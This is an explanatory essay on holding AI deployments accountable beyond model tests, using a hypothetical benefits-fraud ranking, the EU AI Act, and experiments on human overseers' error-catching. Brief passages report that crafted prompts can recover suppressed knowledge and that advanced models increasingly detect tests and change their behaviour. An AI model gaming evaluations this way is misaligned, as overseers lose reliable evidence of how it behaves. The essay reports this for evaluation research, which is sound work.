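# Evaluating the accountability of AI deployments beyond testing the model

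## What accountability means for an AI system in use

Accountability is a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. For an AI system in use, the conduct at issue is that of the company that built the system, the office that uses it and the staff who oversee it. Assessing that conduct differs from model testing, in which engineers measure a model's capabilities, errors or behaviour from its responses to chosen inputs.

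For example, a city agency that pays benefits might have too few investigators to check every claim. It buys a system from a software company that scores each claim for signs of fraud and ranks the claims by score. Caseworkers start at the top of the list, but they can override the ranking. The agency can hold back payments while it checks a claim, and some of the people near the top of the list will have done nothing wrong.

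The software company is the developer here, and the agency is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The system, the caseworkers, the purchase contract, the rules for withholding money and the appeals office together make up a socio-technical deployment, meaning an AI system along with the people, procedures and institutions through which it has its effects. Testers could find that the ranking is fairly accurate without learning whether a wrongly flagged claimant can get an answer from the agency.

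### An actor, a forum and three stages

The definition comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to find out whether European Union institutions had accountability deficits, and complained that the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He narrowed its meaning to a relation in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum. Either can be a person or an organisation.

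Bovens describes three stages in giving an account. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct and justifies it. The agency's director might tell the city council how many claims the caseworkers checked, how many proved fraudulent, and why the agency bought this system. The two sides then debate the account. Councillors can challenge the figures or the conduct behind them, for example by asking why half of all checks were in one district. Finally, the council passes judgement, and the agency may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine or a court order, or informal, such as bad publicity that ends the director's career.

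Scholars disagree about whether the last stage is essential, and some consider reporting, justification and debate enough. Bovens holds that the possibility of a sanction, even one never used, distinguishes being answerable from merely handing over information. He prefers the word "consequences" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but still secure redress, meaning correction or compensation for a person wrongly affected by a decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose a badly run fraud programme and leave it to elected politicians to force a change.

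Several familiar practices fail this test. A web page about the agency's "responsible use of AI" is addressed to nobody in particular, and it gives nobody a chance to cross-examine the agency. Consulting claimants' groups before buying the system is participation, because accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done. An order from the mayor to stop using the system is control, which need not involve any explanation. Bovens does accept obligations that actors impose on themselves, such as voluntary audits. This is rather lenient, because an agency that volunteers for one audit can decline the next.

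A public body usually answers to several forums at once. Bovens distinguishes five kinds, and the benefits agency could face all of them: the city council (political), the courts (legal), auditors and ombudsmen (administrative), the professional bodies to which some of its staff belong (professional), and claimants' associations (social). Each wants different information and applies different criteria, which he calls the problem of many eyes. The council may care mostly about how much money the agency recovers, while a court may care mostly about whether it followed the law. Social forums are the weakest of the five because a claimants' association can often ask questions but seldom has any power to judge or sanction.

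A list of forums shows which accountability arrangements exist, but not whether they are any good. Bovens treats that as a separate question and offers democratic, constitutional and learning perspectives for judging them. These judgments can differ, since an agency might satisfy elected councillors every year without ever learning from its mistakes.

### What has to be in place

In *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) apply Bovens's definition, which was not written about AI, to cases where an organisation has handed part of a task to a machine. They identify three conditions that accountability requires. The first is recognition of authority, which here means that the city grants the agency power to check claims and the agency accepts that the city may call it to account for how it uses that power. The second is interrogation, which means that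 the actor faces scrutiny from outside and does not only examine its own conscience. The third is limitation of power, which means that the forum's monitoring has to constrain what the actor does with the task.

Novelli and colleagues then list seven features that any description of an accountability relationship should specify. They put context first, because without it nobody can say who the actor and the forum are. For the benefits agency, the list might look like this.

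| Feature | Question | The benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Accountability for what? | Fraud control in public benefits, with software supporting human decisions |
| Range | About which tasks? | Choosing, configuring, using and monitoring the ranking; the developer's choice of training data |
| Actor | Who must explain? | The agency, its director, the caseworkers, the software company |
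| Forum | To whom? | The council, a court, the audit office, the claimant |
| Standard | Measured against what? | Benefits law, rules against discrimination, the accuracy promised in the contract |
| Process | How? | Internal review, outside audit, appeal |
| Implications | What follows? | A corrected decision, repayment, a fine, withdrawal of the system |

The exercise is useful because it shows which rows cannot be filled in. An agency may have a long list of standards but no way for an outsider to check them. Its appeals process may be able to correct one claimant's decision but not the system that produced it.

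Novelli and colleagues assume, for convenience, that the forum is also the party that delegated the task. In the benefits case, the city delegates the task, but claimants bear the consequences of errors. A council that is pleased with its savings may represent claimants poorly when their payments have stopped.

Novelli and colleagues distinguish four goals that an accountability regime can serve: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. They use "oversight" to mean the forum's examination of the evidence. "Human oversight" is narrower and refers to people whose job is to watch an AI system's outputs and to correct, override or stop it. Regimes seldom pursue all four goals equally. Novelli and colleagues found that the draft EU AI Act emphasised compliance and checks before use more than what happens after something has gone wrong.

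### Neighbouring terms

People often use four other words as if they meant accountability.

- **Transparency** makes information available, and a forum needs it, but information can sit in public view without anyone having to answer for it.
- **Responsibility**, in the moral sense, can be a judgement that people pass on themselves, whereas accountability needs somebody outside.
- **Liability** is a legal obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and so it is one of the consequences that can follow an account.
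- **Explainability** is a property of the system, which lets a user understand why a claim scored high, but it leaves open why the agency chose to act on such scores.

### Why it is hard to place

Suppose a claimant loses two months of benefits because of a false alarm. The company's engineers chose the training data, a procurement officer accepted the contract, a manager set the score at which checks begin, and a caseworker approved the hold on payment. Each can blame the others with some justification. Bovens, drawing on the political theorist Dennis Thompson, calls this the problem of many hands, in which outsiders can rarely work out who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. People also leave before the results of their decisions show, so an agency may be using settings that no current employee chose.

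According to Bovens, a forum can respond in four ways. It can treat the organisation as a single actor and order the agency to repay the claimant, without having to find out who was at fault. It can go to the top and have the director take the blame for everyone. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is fair only in small bodies whose members decide together. Or it can judge each person by their actual contribution. He considers this last approach the most just, but it is also the most laborious because somebody has to reconstruct each person's part in the decision. All four concern people inside one organisation. In the benefits case, some of the people involved work for a private company, and the council may have no authority over that company beyond the contract.

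Novelli and colleagues point out that an opaque or unpredictable system has much the same effect as many hands, because an unfair result might come from biased data, a programming error, misuse, existing discrimination in society, or a combination of these. Telling these causes apart takes information that the supplier often holds, such as how it trained the system, which errors it already knew about, and what changed in the last update. If the supplier treats this information as a trade secret, the agency cannot fully explain its own conduct even if it wants to, and it may find the secrecy convenient.

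When nobody can reconstruct the whole chain, blame tends to fall on the person nearest the event. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the technological system takes the blame, which protects the system. One of Elish's cases is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, faced possible manslaughter charges when Elish was writing.

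Her more detailed example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so operators inferred from other readings that the system had too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a headline. Later accounts revealed that managers had known about the clogging for weeks but kept the reactor running, and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

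Elish accepts that the operators' actions helped to cause the accident and made it worse, but she objects to blaming only them, because designers, managers and regulators had shaped what they could see and do. Her evidence is a close reading of a few famous accidents, which shows that the pattern occurs but gives little indication of how often. Still, the benefits agency has all the conditions for it. A caseworker with a long queue sees a score with no reasons for it and signs off the hold on payment. When the claimant complains, the agency can reply that a human made the final decision.

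### What EU law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, splits the duties between developer and deployer. Most apply to "high-risk" systems, which include certain products already covered by EU safety law (Annex I) and systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics and the administration of justice. Suppose the agency's ranking is on that list.

The Act's word for the developer is "provider". Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition in an unofficial copy of the text. It also covers an organisation that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. A deployer, as defined in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, is anyone using a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. A city that commissioned its own ranking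 system could therefore have the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

The developer has to make human oversight possible. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. Article 72 adds post-deployment monitoring, which measures a system and its effects after it has gone into use, and requires the developer to draw up a plan for it. Under Article 73, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the developer must report a serious incident to the authorities no later than 15 days after the developer or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. Because the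 deadline runs from awareness, it does not limit detection delay, the time between the start of a fault and its discovery by the responsible organisation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's own duties. The agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell claimants that it is using the system on them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. Article 27, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, also requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

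Two of these duties depend heavily on the developer. The agency monitors the system according to the developer's instructions, and it must keep logs only to the extent that it controls them. It may have little control over them if the ranking runs on the developer's servers. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a rate at which overseers must catch errors.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the part that contains Articles 14, 26 and 27. That part was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products under Annex I. The postponement does not mention Articles 72 and 73, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part, so it is doubtful how much those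 two articles can require in the meantime.

Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give its developer, and the same amendment now allows fines for a breach. This duty covers only the developer's access, so an agency that uses the finished system must still negotiate access in its own contract. If the agency has its ranking system running before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes the design, the agency and the developer have even longer to comply, until 2 August 2030.

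## The case for and against evaluating more than the model

The argument for evaluating more than the model is that an AI system's effects on people depend on the model and on who uses the system, for what purpose and under which procedures. The users, purpose and procedures can change while the model stays the same, so testing the model alone cannot establish how the system affects people.

Suppose the benefits agency's ranking flags 1,000 claims in six months, of which 300 are honest. If caseworkers recognise 80% of the honest claims before they withhold payment, 60 honest claimants lose their payments. If the queue grows and caseworkers recognise only 10%, 270 honest claimants lose their payments, though the model's test score would be the same.

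The logic of this argument is hard to fault, but it does not show how much context matters in a particular deployment, or that anyone can measure an organisation well enough to improve on a model test.

### Five ways to leave out the context

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that research on fair machine learning should look beyond the model. Computer scientists routinely treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues accept that their field needs such abstractions but hold that fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process, not of the software inside it. They describe five mistakes that researchers can make when they forget this.

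The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system that is supposed to be fair. The paper's example is software that estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. Its developer might promise that racial disparities will stay below some limit if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But the software only produces a score, which the court then uses in deciding on release, bail or detention. A judge who follows the scores only some of the time has in effect moved the thresholds, and the real disparity may be larger than the developer promised. If the judge departs from the scores more readily in some types of case than in others, the guarantee may be worthless.

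The portability trap is to reuse a tool in a new setting as if the setting did not matter, when concerns about fairness can differ even between two court districts. The formalism trap is to replace a concept such as discrimination with a formula. For example, under a US hiring guideline, it is a warning sign if a disadvantaged group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's. Software that checks only this figure covers just the start of the legal inquiry, because the employer can then show that its hiring test was relevant to the job, and the applicant can reply that a less discriminatory test would have worked as well.

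The ripple effect trap is overlooking how people change their behaviour when a tool is introduced. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and their habits may shift once they see scores every day. Finally, the solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must involve technology. The benefits agency might do better to hire investigators or simplify its forms, but testing the ranking would not reveal that.

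Selbst and colleagues make a conceptual argument, with examples mostly from criminal justice. They cite studies in which judges did not consistently follow risk scores, but they do not measure how far any fairness guarantee fails in use. Modelling every person and institution around a tool would be impossible, so they suggest drawing the boundary around at least one technical and one social element.

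### Where the existing measures are

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies similar reasoning to systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It divides evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the model and its technical parts, the human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

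Weidinger and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, call capability tests critical but insufficient, and they use misinformation to illustrate the layers of evaluation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether anyone believes those statements depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output, so finding out takes a study of users. Whether public knowledge suffers depends on things like the strength of fact-checking institutions.

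Even the outermost layer, systemic impact, does not fully cover accountability. A study at this layer might find that fraud checks deter people from claiming benefits, without examining whether the agency has to explain itself to anyone. Weidinger and colleagues leave organisational governance to broader audits, which can include a safety evaluation.

Most of the generative AI evaluations in an October 2023 collection, which covered those its compilers knew of, were in the capability layer. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with a more systematic search, which yielded 791 measures from 257 computing papers that proposed ways to assess whether AI systems meet ethical principles. Of the measures, 57.3% assessed the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% the interaction between users and outputs, and 16.2% the data. (The shares overlap because one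 measure can cover several components.) Nearly half of the measures concerned fairness, while seven other principles, including responsibility, together accounted for only about a tenth.

Rismani and colleagues also found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users later experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so an agency could learn that its ranking scored 0.7 on some fairness measure without learning whether 0.7 is acceptable.

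However, the review's database search covered computing papers up to August 2023, so it would have missed an ombudsman's investigation or a sociologist's study of a welfare office. The review therefore shows only where computing researchers had put their effort. The lack of studies connecting model measures to harm is also not evidence that the two are unconnected.

### Assessing the institution before deployment

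If the surroundings matter this much, an assessor could examine them before a system goes into wide use. Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, propose a way to do so for public bodies. They ask whether an institution is ready to use a specific system at a specific scale, and they examine five dimensions:

- **Institutional and operational compatibility:** whether the approvals, staff training and daily routines fit the system.
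- **Data ecosystem maturity:** whether the institution can obtain representative data and has rules for sharing it.
- **Human oversight capacity:** whether qualified people are available to review outputs and have authority to override them.
- **Fiscal sustainability:** whether there is money for maintenance after the pilot.
- **Regulatory alignment readiness:** whether the institution has settled legal questions such as consent and redress.

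The proposal grew out of two anonymised projects in a large public school system. One tool estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, so that staff can refer children who may need help. The team collected data at a school and had an early model within two months. Expanding to more schools took over six months longer, because the team had to negotiate approval and access at each site and could collect data only when the school calendar allowed. The tool reached about a dozen schools. Wider use still depended on better data, on services that schools could refer children to, and on a legal basis for sharing health-related information.

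The other tool analyses recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. The team started it only after failing to get the data for an earlier project. Before any wider use, internal reviewers demanded a comparison with existing screening, a formal route for referrals, protection against stigmatising labels and limits on who could see a child's risk score. Both projects had technically promising models, but neither had been broadly deployed when Legara and colleagues wrote.

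Legara and colleagues use the five dimensions to decide on a deployment's next stage: not ready, internal validation, limited pilot or broader deployment. They do not add the dimensions up into a score. An unresolved legal question might stop a deployment altogether, while a shortage of trained operators might only restrict it to a pilot.

The two cases make it plausible that an institution can hold back a working model, but they are weak evidence for the framework. Legara and colleagues derived the five dimensions from these same projects, and they say that independent teams need to try the framework in other countries and sectors. Model testing could also have caught part of the problem, since a test on pupils from other regions might have revealed that the training data was too narrow. A readiness assessment is also a forecast, so it can establish that a school has somebody to review the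 results but not that this person will still be reviewing them next year.

### What model tests do better

Model tests are easy to repeat and compare, because an engineer can give the same inputs to two systems, or to one system before and after an update. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should at a minimum be able to query a system, because querying gives concrete evidence about that system and requires no knowledge of its inner workings. Testing also takes less work than inspecting an organisation. If fifty agencies use the same ranking, one test can expose a fault that affects all of them, but an assessor would have to visit every office to judge the caseworkers.

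Another advantage of model tests is that engineers can run them before anyone depends on the system, while evidence of how an agency handles its mistakes exists only after it has made some.

Some dangers also come from the model itself, whoever deploys it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that models trained on internet data can learn how to carry out illegal activities. Developers try to suppress such knowledge, but users can sometimes recover it with carefully worded prompts or a small amount of further training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. There may then be no identifiable deployer to evaluate, and good governance at one company does not control how others use their copies.

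Critics can add that judgements about organisations are subjective. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six governance arrangements, from the rules on sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, as strong, adequate, strained or failing on six dimensions, including accountability. Rost designed the framework and made all 36 ratings alone, and concedes that another analyst could reasonably disagree about borderline cases. Rost published the criteria and the evidence for each rating, which lets others locate a disagreement but does not settle it.

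Organisations can also appear well governed without being so. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on accountability for applications of large language models, warns that a committee can exist and meet without any record that it ever changed a deployment decision. Certification may not solve this. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, certifies an organisation's processes and documents, not the behaviour of the systems it has deployed. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that the market does not reward trustworthy firms because buyers cannot distinguish them from firms that only appear responsible. The paper proposes a new kind of certification, which gives it a reason to stress the failings of existing arrangements.

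### How far each side's objections hold

Both criticisms also apply to model tests, though less strongly. Somebody has to choose what a test measures and what result is good enough, and the review by Rismani and colleagues suggests that researchers often leave the second choice open. On staging, Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows what a test contains can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

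The model itself can also undermine a test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* overstates the reliability of querying when it describes the results as guaranteed to match how a system would behave in practice. A finite set of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues report that the most advanced models are increasingly able to detect a test and adjust their behaviour. This makes model testing less reliable for these systems, even though their built-in dangers are the best argument for it. The problem matters much less for a simple statistical ranking like the benefits agency's.

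Two engineers who run the same test on the same version of a model should get much the same figure, but two inspectors may well disagree about whether a committee is "effective". Questions about organisations should therefore be narrow enough for two inspectors to answer from the same records.

Each kind of evaluation also depends on the other's results. If caseworkers override 1% of the agency's flags, the ranking might be excellent or the caseworkers might be approving everything, and nobody can tell which without an estimate of how often the ranking is wrong. A run of successful appeals from seasonal workers could reveal a harm, and engineers would then know which claims to test next to help find its cause.

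Testing a model and evaluating the rest of its deployment are poor substitutes for each other. A model with dangerous capabilities is unsafe to release even if a conscientious office handles appeals, and a claimant wrongly flagged by a generally accurate model may still have no way to get a hearing.

### Four questions about a safeguard

Accountability in Bovens's sense is too broad to check directly, but an evaluator can put four questions to each safeguard that is supposed to support it:

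1. Does the safeguard exist?
2. Is its design sound, meaning that it would work if people followed it as written?
3. Did it operate, meaning that people in fact followed it and it worked over a stated period?
4. Did it change outcomes or lead to correction?

The benefits agency can do well on existence and design and still fail on operation and effect. Its written procedure requires a caseworker to review every flagged claim before the agency withholds money. The caseworker sees wage records as well as the score, has 15 minutes for each claim, and can override the ranking without asking a manager. The agency meets monthly to review holds that claimants have overturned on appeal and to request changes from the software company. An inspector who read the procedure and saw the override button would find little wrong.

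A caseworker who spends 15 minutes on each claim can review 28 in a seven-hour day. But the logs for January to June show that after a hiring freeze each caseworker received 140 claims a day, which left three minutes per claim. The monthly meeting took place twice in those six months.

The effects were correspondingly small. Caseworkers overrode the ranking for 10 of the 1,000 flagged claims, and all 10 were honest. The appeals office later reversed 200 of the remaining holds, so review before the hold caught 10 of the 210 known errors, or just under 5%. If model testing was right that about 300 of the flagged claims were honest, about 90 more claimants wrongly lost money and never got it back. The January minutes record that the ranking was treating seasonal wages as undeclared income. By June the software company had changed nothing, and the agency had not contacted affected claimants who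 did not appeal.

A safeguard can also operate as planned without having the intended effect. Caseworkers might spend the full 15 minutes on every claim and still defer to the score. Wrongful holds might also fall because fewer seasonal workers applied that year, and not because of anything the agency did, so an evaluator who finds a better outcome still has to show what produced it.

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the tools for measuring effects are largely missing. Their review of 122 studies and 12 regulatory and standards documents lists four criteria that no existing instrument measures. Two concern effects: whether human review meaningfully alters a system's outputs, and whether incidents lead to recorded changes in the system or the organisation. The other two are whether all the layers of safeguards are working and whether someone can reconstruct a decision from start to finish.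 The eight public test collections they examined all measure properties of outputs, such as factual accuracy and bias. They found that safeguards close to the model were generally the most mature, while oversight and governance had rarely been evaluated outside simulations.

Their search covered only peer-reviewed work on language models in five databases, so suitable measures might exist in older fields such as financial auditing. They do suggest some indicators, including override rates, review times and the share of incidents an organisation closes. An agency could score well on the last indicator by closing every complaint about seasonal wages without fixing the ranking, so the evaluator would also need to check what changed.

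The four questions also have a limit that better measurement would not remove. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that people can still object to the decision rule itself when every safeguard is in place. A claimant might think it wrong to withhold anyone's money because of a statistical score, however carefully caseworkers review it. A council or a court has to settle that dispute, because it cannot be resolved by examining logs.

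### What an evaluator needs to see

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the internals, including the weights, and retrain the model. Grey-box access falls between these. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, deployment details and internal evaluation results, and can include technical help from the developer's staff.

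Even full access to the model does not replace the documents. In Casper and colleagues' comparison of auditing techniques, an auditor needs outside-the-box access to evaluate a developer's methods or data, and white-box access is not enough. An auditor could have every weight in the ranking model and still not know whether any caseworker had ever overridden it. Casper and colleagues write mainly about developers. To evaluate a deployer, an auditor also needs the agency's own records and interviews with its staff.

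| Question | What to examine in the fraud checks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safeguard exist? | Written procedure, named reviewers, override function | The agency's documents and a demonstration of the software |
| Is its design sound? | Time per claim, what caseworkers see, the ranking's typical errors | Documents, staff and queries to the model; sometimes its internals, to check the reasons it gives for a score |
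| Did it operate? | Review logs, staffing levels, minutes of meetings | Records for the whole period from the agency and perhaps the software company; interviews with caseworkers |
| Did it change outcomes or lead to correction? | Appeals, repayments, changes to the ranking | Case files, claimants' accounts, and queries to the old and new versions of the model |

Querying the model is therefore useful even for the last question, because it can confirm that a recorded fix changed the ranking. But querying alone is not enough to answer any of the four questions.

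Developers often resist giving auditors more access. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers may fear leaks of trade secrets, and that a thorough audit could expose poor performance or weak risk management and lead to legal liability. Their proposed remedies include restricted remote access, inspections on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. A benefits agency has a further difficulty, because logs detailed enough to reconstruct a decision also contain sensitive information about claimants.

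Auditors sometimes cannot get access to the system they want to evaluate. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, which the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records across databases. Amnesty could not get access, and published its methodology and human rights findings instead.

Auditors who get access may still be unable to make their findings public. Eticas, the organisation behind Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, audited a Latin American government's child-welfare system, which used 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. The audit found that, in practice, the model detected poverty. Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but nobody released it, and the findings appeared only in 2026, without the country's name.

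## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Many rules on automated decisions depend on a human reviewer. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world and found three approaches. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be free to depart from the system's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. All three approaches rely on reviewers being able to tell when the system is wrong.

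Reviewers can err by trusting a system too much or too little. Automation bias leads them to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies that found error rates of around 55%, even though the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake. Algorithm aversion leads people to reject a system's advice although it is more accurate than their own judgement.

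### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight on 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first gave 528 members of the public two tasks that stood in for doing a job and repaying a loan. For the job task, participants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. For the loan task, they received a loan worth €4.30, which an investment tripled, and chose how much of the total to return.

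The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy from about 91% to 85%. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had advice from a fair model, and 477 had advice from a generic one. The advice was a grade for each applicant and a breakdown of what contributed to it. The professionals earned more if their chosen applicant had done more sums or returned more money, so they had a reason to use good advice. The researchers told those who received advice which kind of model it came from, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

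Despite this warning, the generic group followed the advice as often as the fair group did. Gaudeul and colleagues put the rate at about 55%, little more than the 50% expected by chance. Most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the advice.

Even this weak influence changed whom the professionals selected. Those working alone tended to favour women. This bias disappeared among those using the fair model and became a bias against women among those using the generic model. Professionals working alone also favoured Germans overall, and the fair model did not reduce that bias. Those using the generic model also discriminated against Italians.

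The preferences the professionals had stated beforehand affected their choices by about the same amount in all three groups, so the advice neither increased nor displaced their prejudices. Someone who preferred men would tend to accept the generic model's advice when it favoured a man and to override the fair model when it favoured a woman.

Thirteen of the professionals took part in follow-up interviews and group sessions. They saw themselves as representing their employer, showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they got no feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Individual overseers cannot fix these two problems themselves, but their employer can. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction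 on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends moving from individual oversight to a wider system that includes organisational guidelines and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

Adding up numbers is a crude substitute for a job, and some participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent two professions. The main result is more robust, because the researchers assigned professionals to the three groups and registered their hypotheses in advance.

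### Biased advice in screening CVs

In a second experiment, people followed the advice much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform, most with little or no hiring experience. In each of four rounds, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to favour one racial group by two to one.

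Participants had no advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI system, with one type per round. For the moderate bias, the researchers copied or reversed the rates at which three real language models had favoured white candidates. Severely biased advice recommended candidates from only one group. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate the following results for well-paid jobs.

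| Advice | How often the advice favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

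Participants departed significantly from the advice only when the bias was severe, and even then not by much. The pattern was similar for low-paid jobs. Participants favoured white candidates 84.8% of the time when the advice recommended only white candidates, and 13.8% of the time when it recommended none.

Participants who called the recommendations unimportant were still sometimes influenced by them. Their choices barely changed when severe bias matched familiar stereotypes, with white candidates recommended for well-paid jobs and others for low-paid ones, but shifted by 49.3% on average when the bias was reversed. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people notice a familiar bias more easily.

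Taking an implicit association test before seeing the CVs seemed to help. The test is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link two ideas, in this case race and social status. Selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job rose by up to 13% when participants took the test first. The evidence is rather weak, because the order of the tasks had a significant effect overall but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' scores on the test also did not predict their choices, so any benefit may have come from the reminder about stereotypes.

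The experiment probably overstates how far people would follow bad advice about unequal candidates. The four CVs were about equally good, so the advice mostly served to break ties, and following it did not lower the quality of the candidates chosen. But the experiment also points to a difficulty for overseers, since no single recommendation was plainly wrong and the bias was visible only across many decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone examines the combined results over days or weeks.

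Giving people the chance to check may not be enough either. *Confirmation bias*, presented at an AI conference in 2026, reports experiments in which people evaluated a system's answers and knew the system was usually but not always right. In the main experiment, participants became more confident in the answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect.

### When call workers caught faulty scores

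Experienced staff with their own sources of information can do better. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

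A software fault then created a test that researchers could not ethically have set up. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high, though most were close to the correct figure. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been well chosen, since more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that score range.

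The workers were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated 57% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 66% of all reports it marked as mandatory. Some of the investigations that followed a mistaken flag may have been justified, since the score covers only part of what a worker has to consider.

The workers had not simply ignored the tool. They investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory before it arrived, and 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers could use the tool selectively partly because they still had information from the call and the county's records, which were correct even when the score was wrong. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, which will not be true of people hired later. The researchers could not vary either condition, so this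 explanation is tentative.

There is also no sign that the workers identified the fault itself. The tool showed a score but not the data behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the problem if they had seen the data. Staff can therefore correct many individual cases while their organisation does not know the system is broken.

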